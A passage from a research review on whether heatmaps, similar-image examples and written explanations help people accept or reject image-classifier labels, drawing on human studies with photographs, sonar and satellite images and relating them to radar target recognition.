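All of Ford and Keane's participants saw examples throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the examples helped or hurt people's reading of Kannada. It does show that three similar images and a standard form are not enough to make up for missing knowledge. People who grew up with a script know how much a "2" can vary before it becomes another digit, and three examples give a newcomer little idea of that limit.

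### Which case a radar image resembles

An untrained person looking at a radar chip is much like someone looking at Kannada characters they can't read. They can see that two patterns of bright spots look alike, but can't tell whether the remaining differences come from the viewing angle, the ground or the type of vehicle. Similar examples would probably make them more lenient.

For a trained radar analyst, the answer depends on how specific the label is. If the software labels a small support vehicle "tank", the analyst may see at once that it differs from the example tanks, as most people do with lorikeets and bee-eaters. Telling a BTR-60 from a BTR-70 is more like telling the dog breeds apart. According to the NIIRS guide, an analyst needs a much sharper radar image than MSTAR provides to identify the type of such a carrier, so even a good analyst might see only that the vehicles look similar.

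Viewing angle is also a bigger problem in radar images than in photographs of dogs. A small turn of the vehicle can change which parts reflect most strongly, so the nearest training images are likely to show vehicles at a similar angle to the radar, and some of the resemblance would come from that angle. An analyst who knows this can discount it, but a newcomer may take it as evidence for the label.

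Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated the everyday-object test with 11 machine-learning researchers who knew the explanation methods well. The six who saw examples decided correctly 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM did so 68.0% of the time. Members of the public had scored 76.1% and 72.6%, so knowing the methods brought no obvious benefit. However, the groups were very small, and none of the researchers worked with the confidence score alone.

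### Heatmap scores and human decisions

Developers could try to improve heatmaps by choosing those that score best on automated tests. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen checked whether this would help people. They scored the Grad-CAM and extremal-perturbation maps with the pointing game and two measures of how well the bright area overlaps a box around the object.

For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the scores correlated at 0.15 to 0.22 with the share of people who decided correctly. The other correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Even the highest correlation would explain only about 5% of the variation between photographs, so developers would have little reason to expect better decisions from picking the maps with the best localisation.

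However, a stronger relation would be hard to detect in these data. About two people in each condition judged each photograph, so the measure of human accuracy per photograph was crude. The calculation also covered only correctly labelled photographs, so it does not show whether a well-placed heatmap makes a wrong label easier or harder to reject.

The salient-object maps contain no information about the classifier, yet people who saw them scored 72.1% on everyday objects and 61.7% on dogs, about the same as people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. On dogs, they accepted only 53.8% of the wrong labels, the lowest share in any condition, but they also accepted only 71.2% of the right ones. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen attribute this to the poor quality of the maps, some of which highlighted irrelevant areas. Earlier experiments mostly found that bad heatmaps changed little. Here the maps seem to have made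 people stricter, but their sensitivity was 0.46, almost the same as with the confidence score alone.

### Marking the parts that match

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two classifiers that show people which parts of similar images the classifier matched. Each classifier first finds the 50 training images most like the new one overall. It then divides the images into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and ranks the 50 again by how closely the best five pairs of patches match. It predicts the most common label among the top 20 and shows the person up to five of the images with that label, with boxes around the matching patches.

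These explanations are more faithful than examples chosen after the decision, because the classifier uses the marked patches to rank the images. One illustration shows an ibex against a cloudy blue sky. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier labelled it a parachute because the sky resembled the sky in parachute photographs. A patch-matching classifier mostly matched patches on the animal and labelled it correctly.

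The researchers tested the explanations on 709 people, using one collection of images of everyday objects and another of 200 bird species. About 60 people saw each combination of explanation type and collection. Half of the labels were right. The table shows the results for birds with the more successful of the two patch-matching classifiers. The sensitivity, the threshold and some of the acceptance rates are derived from the published figures.

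| Help with bird photographs | All labels accepted | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74.3% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nearest images | 81.5% | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Patch-matched images, no boxes | 76.9% | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| Patch-matched images with boxes | 66.3% | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

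People who saw the boxes rejected 33.7% of all labels, compared with 25.7% for those without an explanation and 18.5% for those with ordinary nearest images. They made correct decisions 69.7% of the time, significantly more often than either of those groups or people who saw the same images without boxes. Results were similar for the other patch-matching classifier. People accepted 49.7% of the wrong labels with its boxes and 64.6% without them.

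The comparison with and without boxes is the cleanest, because both groups judged the same classifier and had the same examples. The boxes reduced wrong acceptances by almost 15 points, but also right acceptances by almost 7. Sensitivity was 1.17 in both groups, so by this measure the boxes made people stricter without helping them tell right labels from wrong ones. A warning to be careful might have had much the same effect. The sensitivity calculation uses group averages, which can hide differences between people.

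Accepting fewer labels improved accuracy because half the labels were wrong. These classifiers are about 85% accurate on birds. If 85% of the labels had been right, the same acceptance rates would give 81.1% correct decisions with boxes and 86.8% with ordinary nearest images, compared with 85% from accepting every label. Boxes could still be the better choice where a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong rejection, as it may in target recognition.

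Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest two reasons for the extra rejections. The patch-matching classifiers tended to show more varied images, which gave people more evidence against a wrong label. Some boxes also fell on the background, which may have made people doubt the match. That doubt would help a reviewer if a box marked the grass beside a vehicle. On an MSTAR chip, however, the patches would be as coarse as the cells of a 4 by 4 Grad-CAM map, so a box would often contain both vehicle and ground.

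The results for everyday objects were less favourable. People accepted 28.9% of the wrong labels without an explanation, 43.8% with ordinary nearest images, and 36.1% and 40.3% with the two kinds of boxes. When a classifier labelled a tow truck a cab, all six people who saw no examples rejected the label, but three of the six who saw examples accepted it.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that examples help with everyday objects, but in that 2021 study every group judged the same network's output on the same photographs. In 2022, each classifier labelled its own set, so people with different explanations faced different mistakes. A nearest-neighbour classifier also goes wrong precisely when most of the closest images have the wrong label, so its mistakes tend to come with convincing examples. The 2021 experiment is therefore the better test of adding examples to an existing network.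 The 2022 results suggest a risk in replacing that network with one that decides by similarity.

### Heatmaps on the retrieved images

Another way to combine the two formats is to put a heatmap on each pair of similar images. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, using TraffickCam, a search tool that helps analysts identify the hotel rooms in photographs linked to human trafficking. A user submits a picture of a room, and the tool returns the most similar pictures from a large database. Matching is difficult because rooms in different hotels can look almost identical and rooms in the same hotel can vary a lot.

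The researchers recruited 54 people on a university campus and randomly gave half of them a button that showed which parts of a pair of images had contributed most to their similarity. Everyone tried to identify the hotel in each of four photographs, two easy and two hard. They could list several hotels in order, and scored 1 if the right hotel came first, 0.5 if second and so on, and 0 if it was missing.

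The average score for the easy photographs was 1.00 with heatmaps and 0.98 without them. For the hard ones, it was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without. Heatmaps did not significantly change either the scores or the time people took. Participants who understood image search well scored higher on the hard photographs, whether or not they had heatmaps. In this group, those with heatmaps were less confident than those without (p = .03), although they did about equally well.

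The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also left out seven people who never used the button, about a quarter of those who had it. The remaining 19 had chosen to use the heatmaps and may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The number of people who ignored the button also matters to anyone planning to offer explanations on request.

Several participants said they compared headboards, lamps or carpets first and then used the heatmap to check their impression. In one pair of images that Wazzan and colleagues discuss, the heatmap marked the decorative scarves on two beds. A close look showed that the scarves had different stripes, which was evidence against the match. A vehicle analyst could use a heatmap in the same way if the marked part is sharp enough to compare.

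### Examples from rival classes

All the examples so far came from the class that the software had chosen, or from a search that left the user to find the alternatives. *PCNN* (2023) instead proposes showing the nearest image from each of the most probable classes. Someone checking the label "Caspian tern" would then see the closest Caspian tern beside the closest examples of other likely species, and would judge which one the bird most resembles instead of only whether it looks like a Caspian tern.

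In an experiment with 60 people, those who saw examples only from the top class decided correctly 54.55% of the time. Those who also saw examples from rival classes did almost 10 percentage points better and accepted fewer wrong labels. This is the most promising result for similar examples on look-alikes. But top-class examples are a weak baseline. They made people worse at judging dog breeds than the confidence score alone did, so some of the gain may come only from undoing that harm. Seeing several candidates may also make people stricter, as the boxes did, which could raise overall accuracy without improving their judgement.

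Research on other kinds of advice supports the general idea. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which does not concern images, cites earlier work in which evidence for an alternative answer reduced overreliance more than explanations supporting the software's answer did. It tests presenting such evidence only when a user's trust is high, with the aim of reducing overreliance without an equal rise in underreliance.

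For a vehicle labelled BTR-70, the software could place the nearest BTR-70 and the nearest BTR-60 beside the chip. The analyst could then see which alternative to consider and where the two types differ, which examples of the BTR-70 alone cannot show. The comparison would be fair only if both examples had been recorded from similar angles, so printing the collection angle under each would help.

If a vehicle type is missing from the library, the rival examples cannot include it. Every image on the screen then shows the wrong vehicle, and the analyst has to notice that none of them matches.

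## Experiments in which people had to find a spurious cue

Müller found heatmaps most clearly useful for detecting bias in a model. In experiments on this task, researchers plant a cue in the training images so that they know what the model has learned, then check whether people notice the cue. A developer or buyer faces much the same task when deciding whether a recognition model is fit to use.

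### Wolves in the snow

The best-known example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

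The researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

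This is one of the strongest results in favour of heatmaps, but the design probably exaggerates it. No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. The two errors were strong hints, and 12 students had spotted the snow before they saw any explanation. Snow is also easy to recognise and name.

In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, members of the public compared two classifiers that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One relied on incidental words such as "Posting" and "Host", and its accuracy was 94.0% on posts from the original collection but 57.3% on new websites. The other was trained on posts without many of these words and scored 88.6% and 69.0%. After seeing a few posts with the most influential words highlighted, most people chose the second classifier, despite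 its lower score on the original collection. They did better when software picked posts that together covered the most important words. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out how to pick images in the same way. This is harder for images because someone has to interpret a highlighted patch of ground, whereas a highlighted word is already a named cue.

Colin and colleagues (2022) also used a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background, but they asked people to predict its answers to new photographs. Heatmaps helped people predict this classifier's answers, but not those of a classifier that distinguished two similar fox species. Fel and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, found the same pattern with explanations built from recurring image parts. Someone who knows that a model relies on snow can guess how it will classify the next snowy picture, but knowing that it relies on a fox's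 face is much less useful when both species have similar faces.

### Captions that people misjudged

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the researchers told people what the possible cue was. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. For one network the captions always named the object, and for others some or all of them were random words. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture rather than the caption.

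Fifty crowd workers each saw sets of four pictures with heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly judged which mattered more in 52% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw heatmaps from the network trained with reliable captions thought the caption mattered more. The workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

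The questions named the cue, so these workers only had to judge from the heatmaps whether the network used it, and they could not. The choice of heatmap method may explain part of the difference from the wolf experiment. The captions experiment used SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Whenever one method gave people the right impression, the other did not, so a developer who did not already know the answer could not tell which to believe.

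The same paper proposes a different kind of explanation, TCAV, which measures how sensitive a label's score is to a concept that the user names, such as captions. The user supplies example images of the concept. TCAV's scores closely matched what the networks relied on. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) combines this approach with heatmaps and reports a similar test, in which its explanations conveyed the more important concept 98.33% of the time, compared with 71.67% for Grad-CAM and 65.83% for Integrated Gradients. However, the questions appear to have been prompts given to an AI model, so the figures are weak evidence about people.

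### Would you recommend this model?

Noticing a spurious cue is only useful if it changes the decision. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was trained on images of dogs pasted onto particular backgrounds, such as a bamboo forest or a canyon.

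This model's median ratings with the three heatmap methods were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Some recommended the model anyway, and participants as a group did not reject it as firmly as models with other faults. For example, a model trained on wrong labels received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, which participants explained mostly by its wrong answers.

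In a separate computer test with birds pasted onto sky and dogs onto bamboo, all the heatmap methods the researchers tried gave weight to the background, so the heatmaps themselves were not to blame, at least in that test. Participants apparently saw that something was odd but did not consider it serious enough to reject the model. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much the heatmaps added. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have relied on the labels because they knew the dog breeds. It is unclear what people would do with images they could not judge for themselves, such as radar images shown to someone without training.

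Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They had 200 people rate dog-breed models on the same scale and warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues. Some people saw only the model's labels, while others also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

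| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only the labels did not. But the heatmap group's median rating of 3 for the faulty model means they were undecided, and the warning did not lower it. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude, so small differences between groups may mean little.

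Influential training images, which are closely related to similar examples, did not help people tell the two models apart at all. Someone looking for a hospital tag would have to examine an X-ray with a tag and notice that the training images beside it have tags too. Adebayo and colleagues also found that more of these images came from the correct class when the model relied on a spurious cue. A person who checks only whether the examples have the right label would therefore find the faulty model more reassuring.

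### Cues without a shape

The 2022 study also shows why some cues are harder to find. The researchers trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with one of three cues: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images changed the network's prediction to the label associated with the cue more than 85% of the time. They then used a measure of visual similarity to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue. Unrelated images score close to 0, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity.

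For the tag, average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the images and the method. For the blur, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, although the networks relied on it and the researchers knew exactly where it was. Unlike a tag, which has edges and a definite place, blur is a property of a whole area, and a heatmap that highlights the area does not show which of its properties matters.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". No highlighted segment can explain the decision, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

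Radar clutter is also hard for people to recognize as a spurious cue. Networks can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the clutter alone, but they seem to rely on the brightness and texture of the grass, which offers nothing as noticeable as a tag. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would only highlight ordinary-looking ground, and the analyst would have to guess that one patch of grass differs from another in some way the network can detect. Snow behind a wolf is much easier to see, so results from that experiment are a poor guide to how often analysts would find the cue in clutter.

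Heatmaps can also suggest that a model relies on a cue when it does not. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and made heatmaps for networks that did not rely on it. With dog photographs, these heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal tag heatmap, almost as high as the 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty networks' heatmaps. People looking at such heatmaps would have little chance of telling the two kinds of network apart. This may also be why the crowd workers thought the cab networks relied on the captions. A bright spot on a sign or a vehicle marking therefore does not prove that the model uses that feature. To test this, a developer should remove or change the feature and see whether the label changes.

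According to Adebayo and colleagues, a heatmap can confirm a visible cue only if the person examines images that contain the cue and the software computes the heatmap for the label that goes with it. Someone who does not yet suspect the cue may meet either condition only by luck.

### Software that searches for shortcuts

People can look through only so many heatmaps, and some cues are rare. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, cite a well-known case in which watermarks appeared on about 20% of the horse pictures in a standard collection. Their method divides each image into named parts, such as eyes, hooves and watermark, and averages the heatmap over each part. With A for the heatmap and Z for the number of pixels in a part,

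mean importance of a part = (1/Z) Σ A(x, y), summed over the pixels in that part.

The software then combines the results for each named part across all the images. It can find a watermark even if the watermark is in a different corner of each image.

They tested this by adding watermarks to a growing share of the zebra pictures in a collection of horse and zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the combined results once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one. At 25%, the network's accuracy still differed by only 3.6 points between test images with and without watermarks, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely have revealed the problem. However, the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, and the method is less useful for a cue that nobody has thought to name.

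It might suit radar chips fairly well, because outlines of the vehicle, shadow and clutter already exist for MSTAR. A high average heatmap value over the clutter would be a useful warning if the heatmaps were sound.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding cues that people cannot see. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the suspect network, one trained on balanced data for the same task, and one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex from a brain scan. The method ranks image regions by their importance to each network. If the suspect and attribute networks share a pattern of important regions that the balanced network does not explain, the suspect network may be using a shortcut.

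This first method produces one result for a whole dataset, which can hide a cue that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the comparison for each image and groups images with similar patterns. Across five collections of photographs and medical images, it found that one dataset can contain several shortcut patterns with different error rates. A developer who stops searching after finding one plausible fault could miss the others.

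Both methods require someone to suspect an attribute and label it in the data. With ATRNet-STAR, a developer could use the type of scene as the attribute, but MSTAR has no public labels for the patches of grass.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, present a method that finds the training images that most influenced a single prediction, then makes a heatmap on each to show which part was responsible. In one demonstration, they put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which looked reasonable but did not explain the mistake. Their method retrieved a training picture of a sheep with a red square and highlighted the square.

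This could address a weakness of each format, because an ordinary heatmap cannot mark something missing from the image, and similar examples do not show which part of them matters. But the cue was a red square, which is about as visible as a cue can be. The calculation also scores training images by how they affect the prediction of the correct label, and a reviewer does not know that label. Using the nominated label instead would show what supported the nomination, but might not reveal what was missing.

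None of these four papers lists an experiment with people among its contributions. Their methods may well find cues that people miss in individual heatmaps, but somebody still has to interpret the output and decide whether the model is acceptable. The quality testers in the 2020 study often failed at that last step.

### From auditing a model to reviewing one nomination

Someone auditing a model can spend days comparing many images, including ones chosen because they contain a suspected cue. Finding that the model relies on the background is a good reason to reject or retrain it. A reviewer, however, sees one nomination, often under time pressure, and has to judge the object rather than the model.

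The students in the wolf experiment were right not to trust the classifier because it relied on snow, but the same reasoning would have made them poor reviewers of its individual answers. Suppose the ten photographs showed five wolves and five huskies. The classifier would then have labelled five animals "wolf", all of them in snow, and four of those labels would have been right. A reviewer who rejected every "wolf" label that rested on snow would catch one error and reject four correct labels.

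The other error would be even harder to catch from a heatmap. The classifier called a wolf a husky because the image had no snow, so the heatmap had nothing suspicious to highlight. A model could similarly mislabel a tank parked away from the ground where tanks usually appeared in the training images, with a heatmap centred on the vehicle.

A heatmap can make a wrong label seem reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues show a picture of an acoustic guitar that a network labelled "electric guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, and the researchers argue that this should increase trust in the network because its mistake was reasonable. That may be sensible in an audit, but for a reviewer the label is still wrong, and the explanation may make it easier to accept.

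People can recognise a large, familiar and separate cue when a heatmap marks it clearly, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to overhead imagery. If the heatmap highlights a fuel truck beside the nominated vehicle, a reviewer may well notice and look at the vehicle again. The experiments give much less reason to expect this with grass texture, or with a cue that is absent. They also measured whether people understood or trusted a model, not how many wrong labels they accepted, so even the wolf result does not show that heatmaps lower the wrong-acceptance rate.

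An audit's findings may be more useful to reviewers than the heatmaps that helped produce them. If developers discover that a model tends to call any vehicle in a revetment a tank, they can tell reviewers and attach a warning whenever the model nominates a vehicle in a revetment as a tank. Achara and colleagues offer some support for this, since membership in their shortcut groups helped identify sets of images that contained a large share of a model's errors. The warning would have to be specific. In the 2022 study, telling people about possible spurious cues did not make those with heatmaps reject the faulty model, and a general notice that the software may rely on the background could easily have as little effect.

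## Experiments on sonar, radar and satellite images

Most people in the experiments so far could see what a photograph showed, even if they couldn't name the bird or the breed of dog. Sonar and radar images are much harder to read, and an object in a satellite scene may be only a few dozen pixels wide. An explanation can help more when the image is hard to read, but the person is also less likely to notice when it supports a wrong answer. Only a few experiments have tested people on such images, and they cover quite different kinds of help.

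### Heatmaps for mine hunters

The most direct test of heatmaps on trained operators comes from naval mine hunting. According to *Deep Mix*, crews usually first sweep a broad area with sonar to find possible threats, then examine them more closely. The work is slow, especially where the seabed has many rocks and other mine-like objects. Synthetic aperture sonar builds its images from echoes collected along a path, as SAR does with radio waves. An object typically appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it.

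Richard and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, studied whether heatmaps are useful to operators working with recognition software. The software performs almost as well as human experts, but operators hardly accept it, which the researchers attribute to its complex decision-making. They compared several methods of producing heatmaps for convolutional networks that classify sonar images. They then tested operators with different levels of help, ranging from no help to the software's classification with a heatmap.

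The heatmaps did not improve the operators' classifications and made their responses slower, but half of the operators saw some use in them. An earlier conference paper from the same project, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measures used: the probability of a correct classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions. It reports the same outcome, so the two papers are best counted as one piece of evidence.

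The heatmaps slowed the operators without measurably improving their classifications. The extra time would be worthwhile if operators used it to reject wrong labels, but we would then expect better classifications, unless the gain was too small to detect or an equal loss on correct labels cancelled it. The second is a real possibility, since overall results on photographs have hidden opposite effects on right and wrong labels. Inexperience and unfamiliar images are unlikely explanations, however, because the participants were operators doing a version of their own job.

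Others in the field are more optimistic. Arhant (2024), in *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*, presented heatmaps and uncertainty estimates as ways to check software that maps seabed types for mine countermeasures, arguing in part that they help to identify biases. That is compatible with the operator tests, because auditing a model is a different task from classifying one object. Building trust is a more doubtful aim, because an operator who trusts the software more is worse off when it is wrong about a rock.

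Researchers still compare sonar heatmaps without testing them on operators. *Can we trust this prediction?*, a thesis on underwater target detection, evaluates heatmaps for 20 sonar images by eye and with computed scores, including insertion and deletion. Grad-CAM and a related method, Score-CAM, gave clearer and better-placed maps than LIME. These results are useful for choosing a method, but such scores predicted human decisions poorly on photographs, and the operator tests give no reason to expect them to do better on sonar images.

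People and software can also work together without an explanation for each label. In *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, Tellez (2019) used sonar images from real mine-countermeasures exercises off the Belgian coast. Tellez divided the images between expert operators and algorithms using a map of how difficult it was to recognise objects on each part of the seafloor. This lets operators concentrate on the areas that need their attention. A similar system for overhead imagery might treat vehicles on open ground differently from those among buildings or trees.

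### How far sonar resembles radar

Recognizing targets in seabed sonar is much like recognizing them in radar. Both sonar and radar use reflected waves to produce grainy images that take training to read, with bright echoes and shadows that change with the viewing angle. In both, the software picks out a small object from natural clutter, and the operator often cannot tell what the object is from the image alone.

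Errors have different consequences in mine hunting and target recognition. A mine hunter who mistakes a rock for a mine wastes time by sending a vehicle or a diver to look at it, but one who dismisses a real mine may lose a ship. Mine hunters therefore have good reason to be lenient about accepting nominations. In target recognition, a wrong acceptance is usually the more serious mistake, and a heatmap might affect people differently when they have reason to be strict.

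The categories also differ. A mine hunter mainly has to separate mines from harmless objects, and even recognising the kind of mine is a different problem from telling a BTR-60 from a BTR-70. The sonar result is therefore most relevant to deciding whether a nominated object is a military vehicle at all, and less relevant to distinguishing types that look alike.

### When the software misjudges a damaged building

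An experiment with satellite images of disaster areas shows more clearly what happens when the software is wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (Morrison, Shin and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of images from before and after a disaster. Online workers first practised on 27 pairs. Their task was to find the damaged building and rate the damage as none, minor, major or destroyed.

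The explanations came from people, too. In a first study, 60 workers rated ten pairs, marked their evidence on the images and wrote explanations to convince others. The researchers found four common kinds of explanation:

- a causal argument, for example that the ground shows flooding, so the water has probably damaged the building;
- a comparison of the images from before and after the disaster;
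- the extent of the damage to the building itself, such as the loss of most of its roof;
- the number of damaged buildings in the scene.

In a second study, the researchers presented some of these explanations to 60 other workers as the output of an AI system. Each person judged each of four pairs in five stages. They first saw only the images, then the supposed AI's damage rating, then its marks on the image, then a written note on each mark, and finally an overall explanation. At every stage, they gave their own rating and placed a pin on the damage.

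The AI's rating was wrong for one of the four pairs. Between the second and fifth stages, people who saw any of the three non-causal explanations became less accurate, because some gave up a correct rating to agree with the AI. Those who saw a causal argument did significantly better than each of the other groups. Their accuracy rose steeply at the fourth stage, when the written notes appeared, which suggests that the notes, rather than the marks, helped them notice the error. One participant adopted the AI's wrong rating, then disagreed with its reasoning and returned to their original answer.

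It makes sense that a causal argument would be easier to reject than a bright area on a heatmap, because a person can check the argument's claims. If software labelled a shape as a vehicle because fresh tracks led up to it, a reviewer could look for the tracks and consider whether they supported the label. With a heatmap of the same ground, the reviewer would have to guess whether and how the tracks affected the label.

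However, each kind of explanation appeared with a different pair of images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the images. Also, only 15 people judged each combination.

| Explanation of the wrong rating | Image pair | Difference from the causal argument |
|---|---|---|
| Causal argument | Santa Rosa wildfire | – |
| Before-and-after comparison | Hurricane Florence | p = .008 |
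| Extent of damage to the building | Midwest flooding, one scene | p = .035 |
| Number of damaged buildings | Midwest flooding, another scene | p = .001 |

The wildfire pair was one of the two easiest in the first study, because the building had burnt to the ground. The pair with the extent-of-damage explanation was one of the two hardest. Morrison and colleagues compared changes between stages to allow for such differences in difficulty, but this only partly solves the problem, because people can more easily return to the right answer when the picture makes it obvious, whatever explanation they have read.

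The results also depend on the starting point. Changes in accuracy measured from the first stage, before the AI's rating appeared, did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .67), but the groups did differ in how often they ended up agreeing with the AI (p = .026). Agreement can change without accuracy changing because there were four damage levels, so someone who rejects a wrong rating may choose another wrong one. The causal argument may mainly have helped people recover from the influence of the rating. No group looked at the images five times with only the rating, so some of the changes could also come from repeated looking.

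When the AI's rating was right, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy between the second and fifth stages. People generally found the explanations most helpful when the AI was right about both the damage and its location. But when the AI gave the same wrong rating as they had, several said that it had confirmed their judgement.

People wrote these explanations to persuade, so the experiment shows how different arguments affect a reader. It does not test whether recognition software can report its own reasons in this form. A model that writes text could produce a plausible causal argument for almost any label, and a reviewer might rely on that argument even if it had little to do with what determined the label.

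### Marks that show where to look

The causal arguments had a serious drawback. In another of the four cases, the AI rated the damage correctly but marked the wrong place. People who saw the marks for a causal argument moved their pins away from the actual damage more often than those who saw the marks for a before-and-after comparison or for the extent of damage (p = .019 for each). This happened at the third stage, before any of the text was visible, and people became more confident at the same time.

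The marks alone misled people. Morrison and colleagues suggest this happened because people who write causal arguments tend to mark possible causes, such as floodwater, which draws others to the wrong place. In target recognition, a perfectly faithful heatmap could similarly lead an analyst to the wrong spot if it highlighted the ground or a neighbouring object that had influenced the label.

This comparison also depends on the images used. The before-and-after marks appeared on an earthquake scene where none of the 60 workers in the first study had found the damaged building. If hardly anyone in the second study could find it either, wrong marks could not have lowered their accuracy much. The result is good evidence that marks can mislead people, but weaker evidence that the marks of causal arguments are especially dangerous.

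The experiments in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) tested highlights meant to help people search. Online workers looked for a McDonald's restaurant in grey satellite images of American towns. A convolutional network scored each part of the scene for how likely it was to contain a restaurant. In one version, the software drew red boxes around the places that scored above 0.5. In the other, it tinted the whole image red, more strongly where the network was more confident.

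The tinted image shows where an object might be and how sure the network is. It looks like a heatmap, but it doesn't show what influenced a label. Many of the boxes were false positives, since there were six per image on average and no image had more than one restaurant.

Three experiments used satellite images. In the first, 84 people clicked until they found a restaurant. The other two had 90 people each, and a third of the images contained no restaurant. In the second experiment, a buzzer sounded immediately when people clicked on the wrong place, and they could try again. In the third, people had to submit a single answer before learning whether it was right.

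| Result | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks per image (first experiment) | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer (second) | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Seconds spent on an image with no restaurant (second) | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Restaurants found, single answer (third) | 18% | 29% | 34% |

Both kinds of highlighting helped people find more restaurants, and the tint helped more than the boxes. One reason may be that boxes emphasize doubtful and strong candidates equally. The tint also helped people find restaurants that the network had scored below 0.5, which had no boxes.

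The third experiment is the most realistic because participants, like working analysts, were not told when they picked the wrong object. In images without a restaurant, people who saw boxes or the tint were more likely to report one than people who saw neither. The difference between boxes and tint was not significant (p = .34). Showing the network's confidence in finer steps helped people find real targets but did not clearly reduce false reports.

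Highlighting may well have improved sensitivity (d′), which combines hits and false alarms, but probably by less than Kneusel and Mozer report. They give a d′ of 1.90 without highlighting, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with the tint, which are gains of 0.59 and 0.80. By the usual formula, the rise in restaurants found would account for gains of only about 0.36 and 0.50, and more false alarms would make the gains smaller still. The published sensitivity figures therefore do not fit the reported rise in false alarms.

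Poor highlights can be worse than none. Kneusel and Mozer cite Alberdi and colleagues (2004), who studied software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. When the software marked the wrong place, users missed twice as many targets as when it marked nothing. In one of Kneusel and Mozer's own preliminary experiments, people searched for a particular digit among a hundred, and they seemed to miss it more often with random shading than with no shading.

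These results concern searches for objects in a wide scene. They suggest that an analyst who uses highlights to search may find more real vehicles and also nominate more false ones, so a test should count both. They do not show that a graded heatmap on a chip would help someone decide between two vehicle types, because that task involves no search.

### Where radar analysts look

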